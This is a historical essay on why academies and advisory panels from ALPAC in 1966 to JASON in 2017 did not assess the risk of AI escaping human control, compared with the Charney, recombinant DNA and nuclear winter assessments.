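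The 1966 ALPAC report found little unmet demand for translation. In October 1962 the government employed only 453 translators and clerk-translators worldwide. The federal employment service had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time one. In a sample of 3,000 physics abstracts, 76 per cent of the papers were in English, and several studies suggested that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. A translating machine would have had to be very good or very cheap to be worth its development costs.

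The committee recommended less support for work aimed at quick results in translation. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy, feared that agencies would go further and stop paying for computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers. In July 1966 he wrote a letter forwarding Pierce's statement that this research deserved $2.5 million to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centres. The academy printed the letter at the front of the report.

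The ALPAC report probably hastened a decline in American machine translation that the sponsors had begun. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that they had already been losing faith and cutting funds for four or five years. The translation company Pangeanic also considers the report's reputation for killing the field in the United States exaggerated, and points out that projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, notes that the report's main text is only 34 pages long and that some of the appendices had as much impact, especially John Carroll's study of how to measure translation quality.

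Nobody asked the committee whether machine translation could do harm, and it had little reason to raise the question. The programs of 1966 translated badly, and the main risk was that the agencies funding them would waste their money.

### One mathematician's survey, 1973

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) reviewed the whole field of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. According to the American AI pioneer John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council was the main funder of university science, and its head, Brian Flowers, wanted help deciding on AI grant requests. Applications were increasing, and the researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an American computer.

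Flowers deliberately chose someone from outside the field, James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting about fifty people, and he warned readers that the result was a "highly personal view". Charney's group, by contrast, had nine members, most of them specialists.

Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work. One was advanced automation, such as machines that recognise printed characters, and another was using computers to study the brain. He thought both had made respectable progress, though less than their researchers had hoped. He criticised the work in between, which he called building robots. It included general problem-solving programs, and its supporters claimed that it unified the field.

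His main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine facts grows so fast with a program's store of knowledge that a faster computer soon stops helping. Programs succeeded only when people had supplied them with a great deal of knowledge about a narrow problem. After twenty-five years of work, for example, the best chess programs played about as well as an English county club player, and they relied on human players' rules for judging a position.

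The council published replies with the survey. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the middle category was basic research with its own aim, to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour, and that the other two categories could hardly flourish without it. The BBC filmed a debate in which Lighthill faced McCarthy and two British researchers.

Lighthill came closest to discussing the danger of intelligent machines when he described letters from able and respected scientists, whom he did not name. They wrote that a machine with all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. The people he consulted included the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than its makers could design still better machines, in an "intelligence explosion".

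Lighthill therefore knew of the idea that most later worries about machine intelligence depend on. He treated it as a forecast, compared it with earlier forecasts that had failed, and sided with researchers who thought such general systems were unrealistic in the twentieth century. He also refused to consider anything after 2000, because he thought speculation that far ahead was too uncertain to affect decisions about research.

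Lighthill was right about the twentieth century, and a horizon of about 25 years was more than long enough for a council choosing which grants to approve. But it would have been too short for judging a danger. If Charney's group had looked only 25 years ahead, it would have stopped in 2004, well before carbon dioxide was expected to double.

Lighthill's survey had a larger effect than the ALPAC report, though it rested on less evidence. A note published with the online edition describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and the council, which lasted almost a decade. The next large British effort grew out of a meeting in September 1982.

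### A professional society considers loss of control, 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the main professional society for AI researchers. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI asked the panel to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities, to review and respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", and to think about guidelines and policies that might limit what autonomous systems do. The panel's charge cited Good's intelligence explosion by name.

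Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired the panel, which had 25 members, nearly all AI researchers. One of its three groups dealt with the pace of progress and with control. The members discussed the subject by email and telephone for several months, then met for two days in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs picked the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for experiments that moved genes between organisms.

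*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported, in a few pages, "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group on control suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It also wanted research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, and the chairs expected technical work on the idea to clarify how likely it was and what risks it carried.

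These recommendations don't fit together well. A person can reasonably think an event unlikely before anyone has studied it closely, but telling the public so requires more confidence. The panel had no agreed definition of the event. The chairs did not say what evidence had persuaded the members, how many of them disagreed, or how low a "low likelihood" was. Charney's group had at least published a range for its estimate and the steps that led to it.

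The chairs explained the lack of urgency by contrasting AI with genetics in 1975. Biologists had suddenly learned to modify genes and had just paused some of their own experiments, whereas AI had progressed gradually, and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. This described the field fairly in 2009, but it supported a judgement about the near future more than one about the long term, which was the panel's subject.

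Horvitz and Selman described their report as interim and wrote that the final report had not yet appeared. AAAI's page about the panel still offers only the chairs' report, some slides and a newspaper article. A 2012 book reprinted the report as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012), with a comment that compares the subject with climate change. The commentator thought the two were very different, partly because talk of superhuman machines was not only about avoiding disaster, and more and more people would join the work "mostly for happy reasons".

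The panel's view soon lost support among AI researchers. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2009 that developments needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had finally begun to recognise what they saw.

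The AAAI panel's task was closer to a risk assessment than that of any other review before 2020. But no government had asked for the panel, so no official had to respond. Its members were also judging the future of their own research, a problem the academy had avoided in 1979.

### Stanford and the Royal Society

Horvitz wanted the work to continue after his presidency ended. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a study that would produce a report every five years for a century. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) described a standing committee that would recruit a new panel for each report and could set the panel's terms of reference. Each panel would work for about a year.

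One of the eighteen topics the memo proposed was the loss of control of AI systems. Horvitz asked whether this could happen, how, and what people could do beforehand to make it less likely. He added that anxieties needed attention even if they were unwarranted. He expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would continue to matter more than the concerns some people had raised.

The first panel reported in 2016 under Peter Stone of the University of Texas, who had served on the AAAI panel. The standing committee had asked it a much narrower question, how AI might affect life in a typical North American city by 2030. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own or was likely to in the near future. It gave no verdict on the decades after 2030, and its charge did not require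 one.

The Royal Society, a British national academy, published a report on machine learning in April 2017. Its working group, led by the statistician Peter Donnelly, examined what machine learning could do over the next five to ten years and the obstacles to using it well, such as access to data, a shortage of skills and public mistrust. The society had the standing to assess the danger of highly capable machines, but that time frame left little room for the subject.

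### JASON and artificial general intelligence, 2017

JASON, the advisory group that in 1979 had estimated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, published *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* in 2017. The Defense Department's assistant secretary for research and engineering sponsored the report. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means machines, so far hypothetical, that could do any intellectual task a person can.

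In the statement of work, department officials complained that existing robots worked well only in narrow, well-specified settings and wrote that "we must develop the science base" for AGI. The department was considering whether to help build general intelligence, and it asked four questions.

| What the Defense Department asked | What JASON answered |
|---|---|
| Have researchers made the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way? | "Generally speaking, no"; progress remains specific to each domain |
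| Can they create elements of general intelligence for reasoning, planning and solving problems in large, uncertain settings? | Deep learning copes with some partly known settings, such as city driving, but not by means of general intelligence |
| Does anyone understand social behaviour well enough to build systems that users trust and that represent users' goals? | No on trust; considerable potential on goals |
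| In view of the concerns in the "Open Letter on Artificial Intelligence", can people trust these systems to perform correctly, and verify that they will? | Methods for checking them are immature; the department could help to improve them |

The open letter had appeared in January 2015, and its signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Only the fourth question concerned danger, and the department framed it as a question about reliability. A system can do exactly what its designers tested for and still be dangerous if they chose the wrong goal, so a complete answer would not have resolved Hawking's concern.

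JASON heard seventeen unclassified briefings over three days in June and July 2016. Most of the speakers were university researchers, and two represented the sponsor. One speaker, Tom Dietterich, was then president of AAAI and had served on its 2009 panel. The last was Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who had signed the open letter and publicly warned about machines that pursue the wrong objectives. JASON thanked the speakers for shaping its perspective but did not record what any of them said about the danger.

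Its introduction stated that, to most computer scientists, "the claimed 'existential threats' posed by AI seem at best uninformed," and gave three reasons for this view.

JASON argued that the warnings came from dire predictions about AGI, a small research area that attracted attention out of proportion to its size or success, and did not match the research that was advancing fastest. It also argued that deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, might affect AGI only modestly, and saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". Finally, it quoted at length the Stanford panel's passage about an imminent threat.

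JASON cited no survey to support its claim about what most computer scientists thought. The passage's footnotes cite a newspaper article about the open letter, Wikipedia's definition of AGI, and the Stanford report. JASON may well have been right about the prevailing opinion in 2016, but the Stanford panel had said only that the threat was not imminent, and had limited itself to the years before 2030. JASON used that finding to support the stronger claim that the fear was uninformed.

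The small size of AGI research was also weak evidence. It would be a good reason to expect slow progress if general intelligence could come only from the people who were trying to build it. Other research might produce it, or produce something equally dangerous, and several of JASON's own observations pointed that way:

- Since about 2010 the successes of neural networks had been "broad and unforeseen", after a long period in which few AI researchers took much interest in them.
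- People had long thought that the game of Go required general human intelligence, until a Google program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 without any breakthrough in general reasoning.
- There was no clear line between what image recognition could already do and what seemed to require AGI. JASON thought it quite possible that a large enough set of examples would let a program discuss whether a person in a photograph was about to tip a street musician.
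- The boundary between AI and AGI had kept moving as AI succeeded, and JASON expected it to go on moving.

JASON took this history as a reason not to confuse impressive special-purpose programs with general intelligence. That is fair, but because nobody had foreseen the field's successes, the lack of signs of general intelligence at the time was weak evidence about the next twenty years.

The group was much more thorough about ordinary failure. It devoted a chapter to what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, accountability and the ability to verify a system, and judged deep learning weak on them. A neural network may have millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted by training on examples. Two networks trained differently for the same job will have different numbers and will probably give different answers in unusual cases. Engineers cannot predict from these numbers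 how a network will respond to every possible input.

JASON illustrated this with an experiment by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, whose network identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. They then calculated the tiny change to the pixels that would push the network most directly towards the answer "gibbon", and added it to the photograph. A person would still see the same panda, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. JASON thought that businesses might tolerate some mistakes of this type, but that the military probably could not.

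Of all the reviews, this chapter comes closest to a scientific risk assessment, with a mechanism, an example and a testable conclusion. JASON also explained that the problem might be hard to remove because it arises from the huge number of possible inputs, not from careless programming. But it did not connect the chapter to existential threat. If engineers cannot predict what a network will do in unfamiliar conditions, they cannot predict what a more capable network will do either, which affects how confidently anyone can dismiss the danger.

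In line with its answers, the review recommended that the department invest in the fastest-moving parts of AI and support a proper engineering discipline for it. It recommended "modest" spending on AGI because the area was not advancing rapidly.

Charney's group could find the error in JASON's 1979 climate study because the calculation was in print. JASON's 2017 study of AI didn't estimate when AGI might arrive or how likely it was to cause harm, so a second panel would have had nothing to correct except an opinion.

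The Federation of American Scientists (2017) drew attention to JASON's report in January and began its notice with the unforeseen successes of neural networks. ITPro's headline, *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, went further than the report, because JASON had not ruled anything out.

### The near misses

No known report from before 2020 by the American academies, the Royal Society or the Office of Technology Assessment (which advised Congress until 1995) assessed how likely highly capable machines were to cause a catastrophe. This conclusion is provisional, because these bodies published thousands of reports, and one on another subject could include a few pages on this risk. The reports that came closest addressed other questions.

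The National Research Council advised the US Army in 1983 on using robotics and artificial intelligence to "reduce risk", meaning the danger to soldiers. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1985 report on research and development in information technology included AI as a case study, but dealt mainly with funding and foreign competition. AAAI's policy reports of 1994 and 1995 concerned the future of intelligent systems and their place in the national information network. In 2017 the National Academies examined how information technology affected American jobs.

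Two American reviews dealt with dangerous uses of AI, and both treated it as something that armed forces would use, well or badly. The research organisation CNA (2017) looked at autonomous weapons and the technical and operational problems the Defense Department would face as it adopted them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), written for members of Congress, described military uses, including algorithms that were already speeding up target identification in Iraq and Syria.

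The White House came closer to reviewing this risk in October 2016, when a committee of the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy, because the sensible steps for the next few years were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. Like the Schelling panel's case for patience in 1980, this argument fails if the danger arrives quickly. The committee relied on the prevailing expert view and did not publish its own analysis.

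### What each review was asked

| Review | Who asked | Main question | Who answered | Loss of control, or a threat to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Sciences (ALPAC), 1966 | Three federal agencies | Does machine translation deserve support? | Specialists in language and computing | Not asked |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Science Research Council | What should the council make of AI when it awards grants? | One applied mathematician | Not asked; he doubted forecasts of superhuman machines by 2000 |
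| Horvitz and Selman (AAAI panel), 2009 | AAAI's president | What might AI do to society in the long term? | 25 members, nearly all AI researchers | Asked; sceptical, with no estimate |
| Stanford panel, 2016 | The study's standing committee | How might AI change city life by 2030? | Mostly AI researchers | No imminent threat |
| White House committee, 2016 | The administration | How should the government prepare for AI? | Officials | Little bearing on current policy |
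| JASON, 2017 | Defense Department | How near is AGI, and what research should the department support? | JASON's members | Asked only about reliability; called the fear "at best uninformed" |
| Royal Society, 2017 | The society itself | What can machine learning do in five to ten years? | A working group of the society | Largely outside its time limit |

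## Why did no academy assess machine-intelligence risk before the 2020s?

In a December 2003 law on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, Congress included artificial intelligence (AI) in a list of subjects that might need safeguards. It sent the list to the National Research Council, whose committee decided to leave AI out. No other such request to an academy before 2020 has come to light, and no known document explains why officials made no others. Most explanations for the lack of an assessment are therefore inferences, though some fit the evidence much better than others.

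Six explanations seem plausible, and each makes a claim that evidence could contradict.

| Explanation | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| No official faced a decision that depended on the answer | An academy took up a hazard without such a decision, or officials faced one over AI and still did not ask |
| No independent models gave comparable numbers | An academy took up a hazard that nobody could put a number on |
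| The only specialists were the people building the technology | An academy let the builders of a technology judge its dangers |
| Leading computer scientists thought the danger remote | Many of them thought it serious, or an academy assessed something equally distant |
| AI kept disappointing, so sponsors asked about its promise | Sponsors went on asking mainly about promise after AI began to succeed |
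| Computing had a small place in the academies | The gap continued after computing had a place |

### The request that a committee turned down

The worry behind the 2003 list came from outside government. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of intelligent microscopic robots, took the idea to a wider public in 2002. Congressional staff described both works in their briefing paper for an April 2003 hearing, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), and added that many experts had dismissed Joy's forecasts as science fiction.

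The bill discussed at that hearing already required the academy to review the government's nanotechnology programme every three years. The act that Congress passed in December also ordered a one-time study of whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies to ensure its "responsible development". The act named six subjects for the study, including self-replicating machines, the enhancement of human intelligence and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. Joy's essay is a likely source for the list, which is close to his concerns, but that is a guess.

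A committee of 23 under the National Research Council's National Materials Advisory Board wrote *A Matter of Size* (2006). In the preface, the members explained that they had kept to topics with at least some reliable data. They thought that assessing more futuristic subjects, including AI, would be "premature and speculative at best", and chose to address real risks instead of perceived ones.

The refusal was partly reasonable, because Congress had asked about standards, and in 2006 nobody had used nanotechnology to build an AI that a standard could govern. Two studies had found that carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, had toxic effects in the lungs of mice and rats. The National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet assess the risk from such materials rigorously, but it still recommended more research and some precautions in the meantime. It recommended neither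 for AI. Toxicologists could test nanotubes on animals, while the AI that worried Joy did not exist.

The choice of committee probably mattered too. The members listed their fields, which ranged from nanoscale engineering to biomedicine and intellectual property. AI was not among them, though one member worked for a robotics company. So the one time Congress raised the question, it was the last item in a study of something else, and the NRC had chosen the committee mainly for other expertise.

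### Two hazards that nobody could measure well

Molecular biologists went to the academy almost as soon as their new technique worked. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others could splice genes from one organism into another, and had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this led several scientists at a conference that year to call on Philip Handler, the academy's president. They wanted a study committee to recommend specific actions or guidelines, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. Handler turned to the biochemist Paul Berg, who had voluntarily given up a similar experiment with a tumour virus.

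Berg's committee published its answer as a letter in *Science* in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria

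They also asked researchers to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, to consider setting up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. Finally, they proposed an international meeting early the next year, which took place at Asilomar in California.

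The committee had no estimate of how likely an accident was or how many people it might harm. It acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay, and perhaps end, some worthwhile experiments. But it could describe how harm might happen. *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a dangerous gene that escaped from a laboratory might spread among people, animals and plants.

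Nuclear winter is the cooling that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities and forests blocked the sunlight. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen and the American chemist John Birks published the idea in 1982. The academy had already studied the wider effects of nuclear war for the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. That study assumed explosions totalling 10,000 megatons and considered damage to the ozone layer, according to Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reports that Crutzen was also worried about ozone before he turned to nuclear winter.

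In early 1983 the Defense Department asked the National Research Council (NRC) what a nuclear war might do to the atmosphere. Frank Press, who had requested the Charney report, was now the NRC's chairman. In a letter at the front of the resulting report, *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), he wrote that the committee had faced "profound gaps in existing knowledge". Forty years into the nuclear age, much of the basic information it needed did not exist. The committee could not give the simple, unqualified finding that everyone wanted, so it drew partial conclusions, described the uncertainties and recommended research to reduce them. Press called the report an interim statement.

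The National Research Council committee made the problem manageable much as Charney's group had. It assumed a particular war and worked out the dust, fires and chemistry that would follow. Its sponsor had told it to study only the atmospheric effects and leave the effects on living things to others. The committee used computer models and also drew on natural events such as volcanic eruptions, which show what happens when a large amount of fine material enters the upper atmosphere. According to Turco's *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, the Royal Society of Canada and an international scientific committee soon produced their own assessments.

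The nuclear winter report is the closer parallel to the Charney report, because its committee assessed the danger at length. Berg's committee asked for a pause so that others could find out how large the danger was, and made no assessment itself. Both cases show that an academy would take up an uncertain danger, but only the nuclear winter report shows that one would try to analyse it.

### A decision that depended on the answer

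Neither case involved a government decision as definite as Jimmy Carter's fuel plan. The conference scientists approached the academy on their own initiative, and the Defense Department does not seem to have been choosing between particular weapons when it asked about smoke. If the explanation means that an academy acts only when an official has a decision to make, both cases are evidence against it, and the Berg committee is the clearer example.

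A looser version of the claim fits better, which is that in each case somebody could act differently after hearing the answer. Several groups of biologists were already planning the experiments that worried Berg's committee, so its letter could change what they did. Press hoped that better knowledge would keep governments from making decisions about nuclear forces without understanding the consequences.

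For most of AI's history, it is hard to say who would have needed an assessment of its risks. A council deciding on research grants in 1973 needed to know whether the research was any good, because no existing program could have escaped human control. The White House committee of 2016 reasoned almost the same way when it set aside worries about superintelligent machines. This is the best documentary evidence for any of the six explanations, although it comes from only one committee late in the period.

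A pending decision makes a request for an assessment more likely, but it does not guarantee one, and requests sometimes come without a decision pending. In 2016 the Defense Department had to make a decision about funding artificial general intelligence, and a serious estimate of the danger could have changed it, but the department did not ask JASON what might happen if researchers succeeded. In 2003 Congress asked about AI when it had no decision about AI in view.

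### Numbers, and something to test

Berg's committee assessed a risk without any numbers, and the nuclear winter committee did so with extremely uncertain ones. So the lack of comparable models cannot explain why no academy took up machine intelligence at all. It may explain why none produced anything like the Charney report, which depended on comparing one laboratory's results with another's.

Both hazards involved a chain of physical events that researchers could test link by link. A biologist could check whether a modified bacterium survived in the gut, and a physicist could burn wood and measure the smoke. The early warnings about machines could not be tested this way. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be unable to interfere once a fast machine was pursuing a goal, so they should be sure they had given it the goal they really wanted. Critics could look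 for flaws in his reasoning, or in I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, but nobody could yet build a machine to test either.

An academy could still have asked a conditional question. The nuclear winter committee did not have to say how likely a war was, and Charney's group took the doubling of carbon dioxide as given. A committee could have asked whether people could control a machine as capable as themselves if someone built one, and left it to others to predict when someone might.

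How a machine can go wrong depends heavily on how it is built. Smoke blocks sunlight whoever started the fire, but a program written as a set of logical rules and a neural network trained on examples can fail in quite different ways. In 1975 most AI researchers were working on rule-based programs, while the systems that later succeeded were neural networks, so a report that examined the programs of 1975 in detail would have been largely out of date by 2015. Wiener's point would have held up better, because a machine of either kind can pursue the wrong goal, and a committee could at least have asked whether he was right. But a report on that question would have been closer to philosophy than to the Charney report, and an academy might well have hesitated to publish it.

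### Builders as judges

The Berg committee is a counterexample to the claim that an academy needs specialists who are separate from the builders. Its letter cites experiments by four of the committee's eleven members, Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness. As Time's *Doomsday* put it, the academy in effect handed the question straight back to the molecular biologists. They asked their own profession to stop some of its work.

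The nuclear winter committee is a more mixed case. Birks was a member, and so were Brian Toon and Richard Turco, who had written the best-known paper on the subject with three colleagues. They were judging their own hypothesis, a conflict the academy had taken care to avoid in 1979. But climate scientists could study the effects of a weapon that other people had designed, and their funding did not depend on the weapon being safe. AI had no comparable neighbouring science, though that alone need not have prevented an assessment, since the biologists managed without one.

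AI researchers met to consider the dangers of their work in June 1972, a year before the biologists did. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Ten men gathered at Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como in Italy. Donald Michie of Edinburgh organised the meeting, and John McCarthy was among the speakers. Nine of the ten had a background in the field. The other was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a lay assessor.

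The risks they listed are surprisingly modern. They worried that people would lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, and lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems. They also foresaw computers helping "political megalomaniacs", governments using computers to watch and persuade their citizens, and cut-throat competition between countries. The remedies they discussed included controlling access to large databases and writing programs that could analyse other programs.

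Then they put the matter off. McCarthy thought it was "too early to speculate", and the whole group signed a conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. The conclusion did not commit anyone to further work. Michie tried to continue on his own. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour had told him there was little support for it, and he failed to arrange a second conference in 1974, 1975 or 1976. He invited Shirley Williams, a British cabinet minister from 1974, so an influential politician had heard about the subject, but Powell does not mention anyone involved approaching an academy.

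Within about a year of each other, two groups of scientists discussed the dangers of their own research, and only one of them went to an academy. Both groups consisted almost entirely of people developing the technology in question, so that cannot explain the difference. The biologists could name experiments that colleagues were about to do and ask them to wait. Nobody at Villa Serbelloni could name a program that someone was about to write and should not, which made it easier to postpone the discussion.

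### What computer scientists believed

Scepticism about machine intelligence predated the field's disappointments. Good (1962) recalled that when Alan Turing wrote his 1950 paper on whether machines could think, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. People at computing conferences liked to point out that a computer does only what someone has programmed it to do, except when it goes wrong.

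By 1972 experts were divided over the risk from machine intelligence. Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

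The poll is weak evidence. Michie wrote little about its method, and AI Impacts finds it unclear whether he ran it himself, though Powell treats it as a later use of the questionnaire Michie had given out at Villa Serbelloni. Nobody knows how the 67 were chosen or how many of them skipped the question. Even so, an official who had asked ten of these people for advice would probably have heard serious concern from several. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that expert opinion had settled the matter in the 1970s.

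The poll also tests whether the danger seemed too far away to assess. The computer scientists were roughly divided among those who expected human-level machine intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years, and later than that. Seven years afterwards, Charney's group considered a doubling of carbon dioxide that forecasters expected in about 50 years if fuel use kept growing quickly, so an academy was willing to study something that far off. But the carbon dioxide forecast was better grounded. It extended a measured trend in fuel use, and measurements showed the gas accumulating year by year, whereas the computer scientists were guessing when several inventions would happen.

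Expert opinion matters more for the later years. The AAAI panel in 2009 and JASON in 2017 both treated fear of machine intelligence as a minority view that had attracted too much attention. Neither published a poll, but Horvitz and Selman's panel consisted of leading researchers, so its scepticism is some evidence of what the field believed. Officials who wanted to know whether to worry would have asked much the same people. The NRC committee of 2006 reached a similar conclusion without their advice.

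Officials usually commission a study because some scientists say there is a problem and others may disagree. Gordon MacDonald warned about carbon dioxide, and Press wanted to know whether he was right. For most of the period, no computer scientist of comparable standing in Washington was giving a similar warning about machine intelligence. Good worked in Britain during the 1960s, Wiener died in 1964, and Michie directed his main efforts at his own colleagues. The lack of such an advocate could be a separate explanation, although it may simply have resulted from the general view that the danger was remote.

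### Promise before danger

The two best-known early reviews of AI, by the academy's translation committee and by James Lighthill, were written for sponsors who doubted that they were getting value for money. This fits the explanation that disappointment led reviewers to ask whether AI would fulfil its promise. But the reviews show only what those sponsors wanted to know, and the sponsors might have asked about grants even if the research had been going very well.

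The history of the Villa Serbelloni meeting is better evidence, because the meeting's subject changed while a review threatened funding. In April 1971 Michie proposed to discuss threats: unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intellect. He planned to call the meeting "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". By the time it took place he was worried about Lighthill, whose report would be especially hard on his own work. He wrote that February that Lighthill "should either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it". The meeting's final title referred to "social implications" instead, and its terms now included good uses of AI as well as bad ones. The written record gives roughly equal space to hopes, including better education and computer aids for artists, and to fears, including tyranny.

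Powell concludes that the claim that 1972 was too early was "disingenuous", and attributes it to threats to funding and the researchers' faith that AI would itself help to solve the problems. That faith is well documented, since McCarthy had planned to tell the meeting that AI would let people understand the consequences of different policies much better. The evidence for the funding motive is mostly timing. Michie may have widened the agenda because he feared for his grants, or because a foundation and his guests were more likely to support a balanced programme. Someone could also list risks in detail and sincerely believe that nothing useful could be done about them for decades, which was a defensible view given how little the programs of 1972 could do.

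If this explanation is right, the questions should have changed when AI began to succeed, and to some extent they did. The success of neural networks seems to have led the Stanford study's founder and the Defense Department to raise questions of control and trust, but the main questions in 2016 and 2017 were still what AI could do and what to fund. The AAAI panel's chairs had already contrasted AI with genetics, where the breakthrough and the alarm came at the same time.

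### Computing's place in the academy

The National Research Council set up its Computer Science and Telecommunications Board only in 1986, according to a note in its *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). *NSF CISE Celebrates Its 35th Anniversary* (Douglas, 2021) dates the National Science Foundation's computing directorate to May of the same year. Climate already had its own board at the academy when Press wrote his letter in 1979, and the board quickly found Charney. It would have been less clear where to send a letter about intelligent machines that year.

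This can explain only part of the gap. The academy assembled a committee of language and computing specialists in the 1960s without such a board, and after 1986 the board existed for more than thirty years without assessing the danger. The board was well suited to the task because its stated purposes, quoted in the National Research Council's *What Is CSTB?*, include offering a neutral place to consider issues on which action "may be premature". The NRC's nanotechnology committee used the same word, "premature", to explain why it did not consider AI.

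According to the same note, federal agencies and Congress request most of the board's work. If they did not ask, the board had little money to study the question, whatever its members thought, so the absence of requests matters more than the board's age.

The role of membership is harder to judge because no one has counted the computer scientists elected to the academy in each decade. If there were few, few people would have been in a position to propose a study. This half of the explanation remains untested, but it is unlikely to be decisive, since NRC committees regularly recruit people who are not academy members.

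### How the explanations rank

No academy assessed machine-intelligence risk before the 2020s probably mainly because no decision depended on the answer. In both comparison cases, there were people who could act on the answer. A White House committee came close to stating this reason explicitly, and the computing board worked mainly on what sponsors requested. The explanation holds only if decisions made by researchers count, as well as those made by officials.

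Expert opinion comes second. It best explains the few occasions when somebody raised the subject, because the panels of 2006, 2009 and 2017 all gave some version of it as their reason for going no further. It explains less about the 1970s, when many computer scientists thought the risk substantial. The lack of models comes third. It did not stop an academy from acting on recombinant DNA, but it left the 2006 committee without any data it considered reliable, and it would have kept any earlier assessment from resembling Charney's.

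AI's disappointments rank fourth, mainly because they had their effect through the other causes. When a technology keeps failing, officials face no urgent choices and experts have good reason to think the danger is distant, so it is hard to tell how much the failures added on their own. Computing's small place in the academy may have mattered before 1986, and perhaps again when the nanotechnology study went to a materials board. The lack of specialists who were not also building the technology comes last, because Berg's committee managed without such specialists.

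Ranking the lack of agency demand above expert opinion is a judgement that documents could overturn. The files of the NRC, OSTP or the computing board may contain a rejected proposal for a study of intelligent machines and the reasons for its rejection. Expert opinion should rank first if the proposal was rejected because leading researchers thought the idea foolish, but the present order would be right if it was rejected because no agency had a use for the answer.

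## Do today's assessments of AI risk do what the Charney report did?

Governments have commissioned several scientific assessments of AI since 2023, and two groups of experts have written directly about machines escaping human control. Like Charney's group, the specialists in both cases judge other people's research and give governments the results. But no estimate has become a common reference as Charney's 3°C did, and only one study, on AI and biology, addressed a question nearly as narrow as his. The National Academies published that study in March 2025, almost eight weeks after the president who had ordered it left office.

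### The International AI Safety Report

The idea for the International AI Safety Report came out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim edition followed in 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a founder of modern neural network research, chaired all three. The UK government described the interim edition as a summary of the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task.

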